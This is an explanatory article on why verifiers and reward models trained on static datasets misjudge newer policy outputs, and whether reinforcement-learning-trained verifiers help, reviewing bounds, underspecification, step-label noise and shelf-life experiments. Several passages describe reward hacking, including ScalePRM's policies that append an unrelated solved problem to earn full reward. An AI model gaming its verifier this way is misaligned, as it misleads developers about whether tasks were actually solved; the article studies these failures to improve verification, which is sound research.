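# Why reward models and verifiers trained on fixed datasets misjudge new outputs, and whether reinforcement learning helps

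## What are reward models and verifiers, and how are they trained on fixed datasets?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a piece of text and returns a score for its quality. Developers build reward models mainly to score what language models write, because human graders are slow and expensive and automatic checkers work only when an answer key is available. An example of an automatic checker is a program that compares the last line of a maths solution with the answer key. In mathematics and other reasoning tasks, a reward model is usually called a verifier, because its score represents the chance that a solution is correct. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats the two terms as near-synonyms, which is accurate for most purposes.

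The policy is the language model whose outputs are being judged. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more. A policy is the rule that picks the next action, which for a language model is the next token (a word or part of a word). A policy output is a text that the policy generates. A judgement is whatever the verifier returns, either a number or written reasoning that ends in a verdict.

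One of the two main uses of verifiers is in training. The policy writes several outputs, the verifier scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers have used this method since about 2022 to train chatbots to match human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and the reward model then scores the policy's outputs in place of people.

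The other use, best-of-n selection, does not change the policy's weights. The policy writes n solutions to one problem, the verifier scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. *V-STaR* (2024), a paper on training verifiers, includes a small example in its appendix. The policy has written ten solutions, five of them right. The verifier gives its highest score, 0.9, to a right solution, but its second highest, 0.7, to a wrong one. A single solution drawn at random is right half the time. Drawing four at random and keeping the one the verifier ranks highest raises the chance of being right to 143 in 210, or 68%. A verifier that made no ranking mistakes would have reached 98%, since only 5 of the 210 possible draws contain no right solution.

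### From a solution to a verdict

Tim pays $60 a month for cable. He wants to replace it with Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but are 20% off as a bundle. How much will he save each month? The bundle costs 80% of $20, which is $16, so the total is $26 and Tim saves $34.

One policy output for this problem missed the word "each", so it took 80% of $10 instead of $20 and priced the bundle at $8. This led to a saving of $42. The solution is otherwise consistent and reads fluently.

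In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) gave this solution to two verifiers. The discriminative verifier, which outputs a score directly, put the probability that the solution was correct at 0.999. The generative verifier, which writes out its reasoning before its verdict, went through the solution line by line, marked the third step as incorrect, worked out the bundle as $16, and answered "No" when asked whether the answer was correct. Its score is the probability it gives to the word "Yes" as the verdict, averaged over many separately sampled pieces of reasoning (32 by default). For this solution, the score was 0.0015.

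They picked this example to show the generative verifier at its best. It did less well on a second example, about the equation of a line. Both verifiers had trained only on grade-school problems, and this one was harder. The discriminative verifier again accepted a wrong solution, with a score of 0.827, while the generative one rejected it with a score of 0.438, which is close to 0.5.

Verifiers also differ in how much of a solution each judgement covers. An outcome verifier (or outcome reward model) gives one judgement on the whole solution. A process verifier (or process reward model) judges every step, so it can show where the solution went wrong. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained the best-known early example at OpenAI and described it in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). To compare whole solutions, they multiplied the model's probabilities that each step was correct, so a ten-step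 solution with 0.95 at every step scores about 0.60. In their experiments where both kinds of verifier were trained on the same solutions, the process verifier picked right answers more often than the outcome verifiers.

The words "outcome" and "process" describe what a verifier judges, not what kind of labels it learned from. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) makes this distinction. Researchers can train a process reward model on data that records only whether the final answer was right, as some of the reinforcement-learning methods discussed later do.

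### Three procedures under one name

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts an existing model's weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the targets in a dataset. The dataset is static if developers collect it once and do not update it as the policy changes.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) set the pattern for training verifiers in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They fine-tuned a language model for two passes over about 7,500 school maths problems, then sampled 100 solutions to each problem from it. They marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer and trained a separate model, the verifier, for one pass over the marked solutions. At test time they sampled another 100 solutions per problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest. This improved on fine-tuning alone by about as much as making the model 30 times bigger.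 They did not change the language model after fine-tuning it, so the verifier scored the same kind of solutions at test time as it had been trained on.

Researchers apply the name supervised fine-tuning to three procedures with different losses. The one that Cobbe and colleagues used is classification with a cross-entropy loss. Write x for the problem, y for the policy output, c for the label (1 if the output is right, 0 if it is wrong) and r(x, y) for the verifier's score between 0 and 1:

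loss = −[ c · log r(x, y) + (1 − c) · log(1 − r(x, y)) ]

For the cable solution, c is 0, so a score of 0.999 gives a loss of −log(0.001), about 6.9, while a score of 0.0015 gives a loss of about 0.0015. Training on this solution would therefore lower a score of 0.999 sharply. A discriminative process verifier applies the same formula to each step and adds up the losses.

The labels can come from an answer key, from people, or from the policy itself. Checking solutions against an answer key takes little work, but it accepts those that reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues had human labellers mark about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. Between rounds of labelling, they retrained the verifier and used it to find wrong solutions that it rated highly. This made their data collection less passive than most, though all the solutions still came from one fixed policy.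 Later researchers automated the step labels. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes the common version, in which a step counts as right if a language model continuing from it reaches the correct final answer within a fixed number of attempts.

The pairwise preference loss needs no absolute label. Each training example holds two outputs for the same problem, a better one y⁺ and a worse one y⁻:

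loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here r can be any number, and σ, the sigmoid function, maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1. If the better output scores 2 and the worse one 1, the loss is 0.31, and scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss. If the worse output scores 2 and the better one 1, the loss is 1.31. A reward model trained this way learns only which output should rank higher, so its score for one output is meaningful only in comparison with another score. This loss is the usual one for reward models fitted to human preferences.

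The third procedure is imitation of written judgements. The target is now a text v, for instance a line-by-line check of the cable solution that ends in "No", and the verifier learns to predict each token of it from the tokens before:

loss = −Σ log p(vₜ | x, y, v₁ … vₜ₋₁)

Some verifiers are trained by ordinary language-model fine-tuning on written judgements. People can write these judgements, but more often another language model does. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model writes many judgements of solutions whose correctness is already known, and the developers discard those with the wrong verdict and train the verifier on the rest. Zhang and colleagues point out that this filter is weak because there are only two possible verdicts, so a model that guesses will be right half the time and its bad reasoning will get through. To address this, they showed the judging model a reference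 solution while it wrote the training judgements, though the verifier trained on those judgements did not see the reference.

Papers use different terms for a verifier that outputs only "Yes" or "No", with no reasoning first. Zhang and colleagues call it generative because it uses the language model's own vocabulary. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) classes it as discriminative because it gives no justification. The second usage is more useful here because written reasoning might change how well the verifier handles an unfamiliar solution.

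DPO (direct preference optimisation) is another common training algorithm in this literature. Like the pairwise loss, it learns from stored pairs of better and worse responses, but it directly trains a language model to favour the better response more strongly than a frozen reference copy does. The ratio of the two models' probabilities for a response then works as a score, so a model trained with DPO can serve as a verifier.

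GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a full reinforcement learning method. It samples several responses to one prompt and gives each a reward, then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the above-average responses more likely and the others less likely. For a verifier, the responses are judgements. If three of four sampled judgements of the cable solution are "No", the correct answer, training modestly raises the probability of each of those three and lowers the probability of the fourth by more.

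Training on a fixed dataset can be hard to distinguish from reinforcement learning. The survey by V and colleagues classifies *V-STaR* as reinforcement learning, while Zhang and colleagues treat it as a DPO verifier, which would mean that it learned from a fixed dataset of pairs.

### The claim of 2025

In 2025 two groups argued for training verifiers with reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning. Xiong and colleagues wrote in their abstract that process reward models' "reliance on supervised fine-tuning with static datasets limits generalization". In their introduction they wrote, more cautiously, that it can limit generalisation to new reasoning patterns. Zha, Gao and colleagues wrote in *RL Tango* that fixed verifiers and discriminative verifiers trained by supervised fine-tuning are prone to reward hacking (the policy raises its score by exploiting the verifier's errors)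 and "generalize poorly beyond their training distributions".

The two statements give slightly different causes. Xiong and colleagues blame the training method and the static dataset together. In *RL Tango*, Zha and colleagues blame the method even when the data are new. They discuss PRIME, an earlier system that keeps retraining its verifier on labels collected while the policy learns, and object that this retraining is still supervised fine-tuning, which they think limits how well the verifier reasons and generalises. If they are right, better data will not be enough, but if the static dataset is the main cause, supervised retraining on newer outputs might solve much of the problem.

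Neither paper establishes its premise before building on it. *RL Tango* supports its claim that supervised fine-tuning is generally weak by citing Chu, Zhai and colleagues' *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), which compares post-training methods for foundation models in general. Applying that paper's conclusion to verifiers is an argument by analogy. Zha and colleagues more or less present it that way, saying that their reasons for preferring reinforcement learning mirror the reasons for preferring it when training the policy.

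Xiong and colleagues cite five earlier works, including one by Lightman and colleagues. But Lightman and colleagues reported that their process verifier coped with "a modest amount of distribution shift", meaning data somewhat unlike its training data. They tested it on recent physics, chemistry, calculus and competition-maths exam questions, with 100 solutions to each. Choosing the solution with the highest verifier score gave the right answer 72.9% of the time, against 61.3% for choosing the most common answer. This result does not refute the claim, because only the questions were new. The solutions came from the same policy as before, and the worry about static datasets is mainly about what happens when the policy changes.

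Zhang and colleagues' results also show that some supervised verifiers generalise, at least from easy problems to hard ones. They trained generative verifiers only by supervised fine-tuning on grade-school maths problems. Best-of-n selection with those verifiers raised the share of problems solved on the much harder MATH benchmark from 28% to 44.6%.

There are also reasons to think the claim is plausible, though experiments must show whether either half of it is true. Cobbe and colleagues noticed that a small verifier worked surprisingly well with a large policy, and suspected that verifiers often rely on coarse cues in a given policy's solutions to tell right from wrong. Those cues may not work for a different policy. Liu and colleagues conclude from their survey that many reward models, especially discriminative ones, still struggle when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning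 shifts. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise describes process reward models as vulnerable to distributional mismatch. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the proposed remedy, using reinforcement learning to train a verifier to judge steps while rewarding it only for its verdict on the final outcome.

### Two meanings of "fresh rollouts"

A rollout is an output that a model samples during training. The 2025 proposals replace the static dataset with "fresh rollouts", which is ambiguous because two models generate text and the rollouts could come from either.

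Fresh policy outputs are solutions sampled from the current policy. If the policy has started presenting arguments in a new way or making a new kind of mistake, training on these outputs will expose the verifier to the change.

Fresh judgements are sampled from the current verifier during its own training. For each solution, which may be months old, the verifier writes its own reasoning and a verdict, and it receives a reward if the verdict matches the label. Training then makes the rewarded reasoning more likely, rather than teaching the verifier to copy stored text token by token.

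A training method can have either, both or neither:

- Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a stored collection has neither. The solutions and the judgements both date from before training.
- PRIME, as Zha and colleagues describe it, has fresh policy outputs only. New solutions and labels keep arriving, but the verifier gives a score directly and learns by fitting it to the labels.
- *STEPWISER* has fresh judgements only. Xiong and colleagues sampled and labelled the policy's solutions once, then trained the verifier with GRPO on judgements that it sampled as it went along.
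- *RL Tango* has both, since the policy and the verifier take turns to train and each turn starts with new samples.

In *STEPWISER*, the policy finished writing its rollouts before the verifier's reinforcement learning began, so the verifier's training never followed a changing policy. These rollouts are continuations from the middle of a solution, used to label the steps. *STEPWISER* is the easiest of these papers to misread, because it describes the training as online and its abstract mentions the "relative outcomes of rollouts". Any advantage it has over supervised verifiers must come from something other than newer policy outputs, such as the reinforcement learning or the written reasoning. Comparing *RL Tango* with a frozen verifier changes several things at once, so the result alone doesn't show which of them helped.

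## Why can a verifier that passes its tests misjudge new outputs?

Developers usually test a verifier on held-out outputs from the same collection as its training data. A good result shows that the verifier judges outputs of that kind well, but it is weaker evidence about a later policy's outputs, because training is meant to change what the policy writes.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that in practice developers repeatedly collect human feedback, fit a reward model and train the policy, so the dataset is often less static than the 2025 claim suggests. Within a round, though, the policy changes while the reward model stays the same. The data may also be unsuitable from the start. Ideally they would resemble what the model will write in use, with additional hard cases, but Casper and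 colleagues point out that conversations collected from users need not match any particular distribution.

From there a verifier can go wrong in several ways, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for another.

### Old mistakes can become common

Take a verifier whose verdicts are either right or wrong. Let e(x, y) be 1 if the verifier misjudges output y to problem x, and 0 otherwise. Write p₀ for the probabilities of the policy that produced the training data and p₁ for those of a later policy. The verifier's error rates on the two policies are:

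old error = Σ p₀(y | x) · e(x, y)

new error = Σ p₁(y | x) · e(x, y) = Σ p₀(y | x) · w(x, y) · e(x, y)

The sums run over all possible outputs, and w(x, y) is the ratio p₁(y | x) / p₀(y | x). The verifier is the same in both lines, so e is the same too. Only the policy changes, and the new one writes each output w times as often as the old one. Suppose the old policy makes a certain algebra mistake once in 10,000 solutions and the verifier always misses it. The mistake then barely affects the error rate measured on the test. If a new policy makes the same mistake in one solution out of ten, the verifier's error rate rises by about ten percentage points.

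These ratios can be huge because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the new policy makes every token of a 100-token solution 10% more likely, the whole solution becomes almost 14,000 times as likely.

How much the error can grow depends partly on how far the policy has moved. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures this distance as the average of w² over the old policy's outputs, minus 1, so it is 0 for two identical policies. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use it to limit the damage to a reward model. They compare the average score that the reward model gives the new policy with the average true reward. The gap is at most √(1 + χ²) times the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution. The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the reweighted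 sum, and for right-or-wrong verdicts the same step gives

new error ≤ √( (1 + χ²) · old error )

With an old error of 1% and a divergence of 24, the right-hand side is √(25 × 0.01), or 50%.

This is a worst case. To come this close to the limit, the new policy has to write the misjudged outputs 50 times as often as before and everything else about half as often. Another policy could move just as far by favouring a different 1% of outputs, all of which the verifier judges correctly, and the verifier's error would then fall to about 0.5%. So the verifier's error on new outputs depends on both how far the policy moves and whether it moves towards outputs the verifier misjudges.

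The bound is uninformative for large shifts. If the old error is 1%, the bound reaches 100% when the divergence is 99, and a policy whose typical outputs have ratios in the thousands has a divergence far above that.

Tang and colleagues also bound √(1 + χ²) by the product of two factors, one for new questions and one for a new policy. In Lightman and colleagues' test on recent exam questions, only the factor for new questions could exceed 1.

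### Most accepted outputs can be wrong

A verifier's accuracy can stay at 99% while its acceptances become nearly worthless. In this example, the policy often solves the ordinary question and almost never solves the hard one:

| Share of outputs | Ordinary question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 40% | 0.5% |
| Wrong and rejected | 59% | 98.5% |
| Wrong and accepted | 1% | 1% |
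| Verifier's accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Wrong outputs among those accepted | 2.4% | 66.7% |

The verifier's acceptances are less reliable on the hard question because hardly any of the outputs are correct. The verifier is not more lenient there, since it accepts only about 1 in 100 of the wrong outputs, compared with 1 in 60 on the ordinary question.

An accuracy test counts every output equally, so on the hard question nearly all of the verifier's score comes from rejecting wrong outputs. But someone who uses the verifier to select an answer needs its acceptances to be right. If a developer samples outputs to the hard question until the verifier accepts one, the accepted output will be wrong two times in three. A batch of 100 outputs has a 63% chance of containing a wrong output that the verifier accepts, but only a 39% chance of containing a correct output.

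Training the policy to write outputs the verifier accepts turns this into a distribution shift. Suppose the policy ends up writing only outputs that the verifier already accepted, in the same relative proportions as before. On the hard question, these made up 1.5% of outputs, so each becomes 67 times as likely. The verifier's error rate rises from 1% to 67%, below the 82% allowed by the bound, although its weights haven't changed. The same training on the ordinary question raises the error rate only to 2.4%.

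The policy has still improved on the hard question, from 0.5% correct to 33%. But the verifier now accepts all of its outputs, so a developer who looks only at the verdicts will think that the policy always answers correctly. The verdicts also no longer guide training, because correct and wrong outputs get the same reward.

Real training changes the policy more gradually and less evenly. If one kind of wrong output is easy to produce and the verifier accepts it, the policy may learn mainly to produce that kind. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes policies that appended an unrelated, already solved problem to their answers and received a reward of 1.0 despite failing the problem they were given.

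### The best fit to old outputs may not suit new ones

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that even unlimited data from the old policy can fail to remove a reward model's mistakes before they matter. Their argument depends on misspecification, meaning that no setting of the reward model's weights reproduces the true reward exactly.

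Suppose, for example, that the true quality of a summary is 1 − ((L − 300) / 300)², where L is its length in words. Quality rises to a maximum of 1 at 300 words and then falls. The reward model can only fit a straight line. If the old policy's summaries are evenly spread between 100 and 300 words, the line with the smallest squared error slopes upwards by 0.22 per 100 words. If the new policy's summaries are evenly spread between 300 and 500 words, the best line for them slopes downwards by the same amount. At 500 words, the true quality is 0.56, but the line fitted to the old summaries predicts 1.52. Training on more summaries from the old policy would estimate that line more precisely, but its prediction at 500 words would still be far too high.

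The general argument has the same form. As the old dataset grows, training approaches the weights θ° that have the lowest expected loss on old outputs. The new policy needs the weights θ* that have the lowest expected loss on new outputs. By the definition of θ*,

loss of θ° on new outputs ≥ loss of θ* on new outputs

The two sides are typically equal only at the first training step, before the policy has changed. If the reward model could represent the true reward, the same weights would be best for both the old and new policies. Enough data from the old policy would then let the reward model learn those weights, as long as the old policy gave every new output some probability. Language models do so in principle, but the probability of a new output may be so small that no realistic dataset contains it.

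Ackermann and colleagues assume that human preferences generally lie outside what a reward model can represent. This seems reasonable for matters of taste but less obvious for the correctness of a maths solution. A large enough model might be able to judge correctness exactly, especially if it can write out its working. A discriminative verifier is less likely to manage this, because it has to score a long solution without writing out any working.

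### Several rules can fit the same labels

A verifier can fail even if some setting of its weights would represent the right rule. Suppose every correct solution in a dataset has sound arithmetic and a box around the final answer, while every wrong one has neither. A verifier that checks the arithmetic and one that looks for the box would both score perfectly on the test, but they would disagree on a new solution that puts a box around a wrong answer. Researchers call this underspecification, because neither the training data nor the held-out test determines which rule the model has learned.

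In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested for this by training many reward models that differed only by chance. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which controls the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each of the five models five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, for example, they averaged 71.4% on a summarisation task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

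The agreement did not hold when the reward models chose the best of 16 outputs from a policy. For both summaries and chatbot replies, at every size, two reward models with different pretraining chose different outputs more than half the time. Some disagreement is unsurprising, since the models get only about 70% of ordinary comparisons right.

Reward models with a different pretraining seed scored the chosen outputs much lower than the model that had chosen them. Those that shared its pretraining seed scored them higher than those that didn't. All of them were trained on the same preference data, so part of what each one rewarded must have come from random variation in its pretraining. The gap remained at larger model sizes, though the largest, 3 billion parameters, is small by current standards. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that reward models' scores for a policy's outputs differed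 more after the policy had been trained against one of them with reinforcement learning.

On the chatbot task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data were lists, so the data gave little reason to favour lists. After reinforcement learning against any one of three reward models in a group of five, about half of the policy's replies were lists. The same happened after training against the average of all five. Averaging helps when reward models make different mistakes, but here several made the same one. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a policy can move so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

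Whether a verifier is generative or discriminative may influence which rule it learns. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares generative and discriminative versions of a value model, which predicts how much reward a partial solution will go on to earn. On data like the training data, the generative version had a modestly lower squared error. Its advantage grew as the data became less familiar, and on AIME24, a set of competition maths problems, its error was less than half that of the discriminative version. The paper suggests that the generative version had learned transferable patterns instead of memorising features of the training data. The result fits that explanation but does not identify the patterns, and a value model has a different task from a verifier of correctness.

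### Step labels can change with the policy

Process verifiers have a further problem if their step labels come from a language model's attempts to finish the solution. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of these labels. A hard label is 1 if at least one of K attempts reaches the right answer, and a soft label is the share of attempts that do.

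Both labels depend on the policy that writes the continuations. Suppose a step contains an error, and the policy notices and repairs it in 5% of its continuations. With K = 8, as Xie and colleagues used, the step gets a hard label of 1 with probability 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. If a better policy repairs the error 30% of the time, the probability rises to 94%, though the step is still wrong. Conversely, a correct step gets a label of 0 if the rest of the solution is so hard that every continuation fails.

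To measure how common these errors are, Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with the human labels in Lightman and colleagues' dataset. They had seven models write the continuations, and the hard labels matched the human labels for only 61% to 66.5% of steps. Larger models did not produce better labels. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, while a maths model with 1.5 billion reached 65.5%.

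They then asked another language model to find continuations that succeeded only by explicitly correcting the step, and counted those as failures. This raised label accuracy to between 66.7% and 69.3% with the smaller of the two judging models they tried.

Better labels greatly improved the verifier. Xie and colleagues tested it on ProcessBench, where a verifier must find the first wrong step in a maths solution or recognise that there is none. The benchmark's F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions. A verifier trained on 128,000 solutions with plain hard labels averaged 30.4. With the corrected labels it averaged 44.3, and further rounds of training, which replaced labels that strongly conflicted with the verifier's predictions, raised this to 57.4. All the training was supervised and used no newer policy outputs, so neither reinforcement learning nor fresher outputs can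 explain the gain.

Whether a changing label is an error depends on what the verifier is for. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes process reward models, which evaluate whether the current step is correct, from value models, which estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. Automatic labels based on continuations measure that chance. If the target is correctness, the true label stays the same, and a stronger policy may make the automatic labels less accurate because it reaches the right answer after more of the wrong steps.

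*Rewarding Progress* (2024) deliberately makes its step rewards depend on particular policies. A step earns credit partly for raising a separate "prover" policy's chance of success. The prover should distinguish between the base policy's steps without being too different from the base policy. A stored label can therefore become outdated as the policies change, even though the stored solution stays the same.

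### Copied reasoning can go off course

Generative verifiers that learn from stored judgements face a difficulty first analysed in imitation learning, where a system copies an expert's actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell. If a learner departs from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. This is because one mistake may lead to a situation the expert never encountered, where the learner has no example to follow. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 mistakes. A learner that never recovers from a mistake spends about 5 of the 100 steps off course, whereas one that recovers at once makes only 0.1 mistakes on average.

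A verifier's situation consists of the problem, the solution and the judgement it has written so far. Suppose the stored judgements of the cable problem all correctly calculate the bundle as $16, but the trained verifier writes $18. It then has to continue from a line that appears in none of the stored judgements, and it hasn't been trained to notice the mistake.

The problem is less severe for a verifier than this suggests, because only the final verdict counts. Copying errors can spoil the verdict only if the verifier slips at least once, which has a probability of at most Tε, or 10% in the example. The verifier can also learn something about recovering from slips, because rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps judgements in the training data that contain a slip, correct it and reach the right verdict.

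Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy. The learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for every situation the learner reached, and the developers add these corrections to the dataset and retrain. The performance gap between learner and expert then grows in proportion to uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the gap if the expert takes over straight afterwards. DAgger collects fresh behaviour from the learner, but the training is still supervised. The method also depends on mistakes being reparable. According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in T in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during training.

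Later work makes plain imitation look better. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses imitation with the logarithmic loss, which ordinary language-model fine-tuning uses. It assumes that the learner can represent the expert exactly and that the total reward stays within a fixed range, as it does when a verifier receives one reward for its verdict. If the complexity of the model class is also limited, the number of examples needed does not grow with the length of the sequence. Without further assumptions, letting the learner collect its own situations cannot improve on this. Foster and colleagues still think such methods probably help in practice, for reasons that current theory is too coarse to capture.

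*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors can grow with length when the learner cannot represent the expert. A model close to the expert may still exist, but next-token training can settle on a different one, whose squared distance from the expert is larger by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The paper proves that any objective that sums a loss over tokens can have this problem, including those of online methods such as DAgger.

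Their examples of the mismatch include a weak model that copies a strong one and a learner that lacks information the expert had. Verifier training can involve both. For example, Zhang and colleagues showed the judging model a reference solution that the verifier did not see. The proof does not cover reinforcement learning that rewards the final verdict, which has a different kind of objective, so whether it does better remains an open question.

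### What fresh outputs and fresh judgements can each repair

The two kinds of fresh rollouts act on different causes:

| Cause | Fresh policy outputs with correct labels | Fresh judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Old mistakes become common | Yes | No |
| Few correct outputs to accept | Partly | No |
| Best fit differs between policies | Until the policy changes again | No |
| Shortcuts | If the shortcut fails on the new outputs | Not reliably |
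| Step labels change with the policy | Only if the target is the chance of success and the current policy writes the continuations | No |
| Copied reasoning goes off course | No | Yes |

The new outputs need correct labels, because a verifier that labels them itself will train on its own mistakes. With reliable labels, fresh outputs from hard questions include the examples the verifier most needs, which are wrong solutions it currently accepts. Correct solutions to these questions remain rare, however, so even a small remaining error rate can mean that many accepted solutions are wrong. In the summaries example, retraining on long summaries would make the line slope downwards, and the reward model would then misjudge short ones. Developers would have to retrain it whenever the policy changed.

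Fresh judgements add no information about which outputs are correct, because the stored solutions and labels stay the same. A judgement that calls a solution correct because its answer is in a box earns the full reward whenever the stored label agrees. The verifier does get practice in continuing from its own reasoning, including its mistakes, with a reward that depends on its final verdict. Writing out the reasoning may help against shortcuts and misspecification, but supervised fine-tuning can also teach a verifier to do this.

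If this account is right, reinforcement learning should make *STEPWISER*'s reasoning more reliable on solutions like those in its stored collection, but its accuracy may still fall as the policy changes. PRIME, which combines fresh policy outputs with a direct score, should stay more accurate as the policy changes, but its reasoning should not improve.

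## How well do verifiers trained on older models judge newer ones?

A direct test is to train a verifier on some models' outputs and measure its accuracy on other models' outputs to the same questions. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports this test for verifiers that choose the better of two outputs.

The experiment used nine open models, released between June 2024 and March 2025, as policies. Each policy wrote 20 solutions to each question in DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems with known answers. Four weak policies got 17% to 26% of their solutions right, and five strong ones got 42% to 50% right. The strong policies are mostly newer, but Ministral-8B, a weak one, came out a month after Qwen2.5-7B, a strong one. The experiment is therefore a better comparison of weak and strong models than of old and new ones.

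Each test item contains a question and two outputs, one correct and one wrong. Both outputs come from the same policy, so the verifier can't rely on differences in style between models. The verifier judges the pair twice, with the order swapped, and scores a point only if it picks the correct output both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the first output would score 0%.

Singh and colleagues trained verifiers from three base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. For each, they trained an "old" verifier on about 70,000 pairs of weak outputs and a "new" one on about 70,000 pairs of strong outputs, excluding the base model's own outputs. The verifiers learned from judgements written by GPT-4o. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on judgements with the right verdict, DPO on pairs of right and wrong judgements, and training on the sum of the two losses.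 They did not train any verifiers with reinforcement learning in this experiment.

Write A(old, strong) for the old verifier's accuracy on strong outputs, and likewise for the other combinations. The paper defines four measures:

FutureProof = A(old, strong) − A(old, weak)

RefreshAdvantage = A(new, strong) − A(old, strong)

BackCompatibility = A(new, weak) − A(old, weak)

CompatibilityShift = A(new, weak) − A(new, strong)

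FutureProof is negative if the old verifier is less accurate on strong outputs than on weak ones. RefreshAdvantage is the accuracy gained on strong outputs by training on strong outputs instead of weak ones. BackCompatibility shows whether the new verifier can replace the old one on weak outputs. CompatibilityShift compares the new verifier's accuracy on weak and strong outputs.

These are the accuracies, in per cent, on questions that were not in the training data:

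| Base model and training | Old, weak | Old, strong | New, weak | New, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 46.1 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, combined | 58.5 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B, supervised | 45.9 | 41.9 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Ministral-8B, DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Ministral-8B, combined | 56.7 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
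| Mistral-24B, supervised | 47.5 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-24B, combined | 71.4 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Every old verifier did worse on strong outputs than on weak ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The new verifiers all beat the old ones on strong outputs, but the size of the gain depended on the training method. It was 0.3 to 2.0 points with supervised fine-tuning, 4.3 to 7.0 with DPO and 4.0 to 7.6 with the combined loss. (The paper's text credits the 7.6 points to Mistral-24B with DPO, but the accuracies in its appendix show that it belongs to Ministral-8B with the combined loss.)

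On weak outputs, the new verifiers scored anywhere from 3.3 points lower to 2.1 points higher than the old ones, so a developer who switches to a new verifier loses little on older models.

Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend more on knowledge. The effects were smaller. Old verifiers lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong outputs, and new ones gained 1.3 to 4.4.

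### Old training data or harder outputs?

An old verifier might judge strong models' outputs less accurately either because its training data is out of date or because strong models' mistakes are harder for any verifier to spot. The weak and strong test sets contain the same questions, so the drop can't come from harder questions, though it could still come from subtler mistakes.

As a control, the appendix reports the base models' accuracy before any verifier training. Their accuracy was 3.0, 4.7 and 2.7 points lower on strong outputs than on weak ones, although they had no verifier training that could be out of date. After supervised fine-tuning on weak outputs, the same three models had gaps of 4.1, 4.0 and 0.9 points, slightly smaller on average. The control is imperfect because the untrained models scored only 28% to 41%, already close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they had less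 room to fall.

The retraining results give another way to separate the causes. The old verifier's loss is the sum of two differences:

A(old, weak) − A(old, strong) = [A(new, strong) − A(old, strong)] + [A(old, weak) − A(new, strong)]

The first bracket is RefreshAdvantage, the cost of having trained on old outputs. The second is the gap that remains when each verifier judges the kind of output it trained on. Averaged over the three base models, in percentage points, this gives:

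| Training | Loss on strong outputs | Cost of old data | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| DPO | 3.4 | 5.2 | −1.8 |
| Combined | 4.3 | 5.8 | −1.6 |

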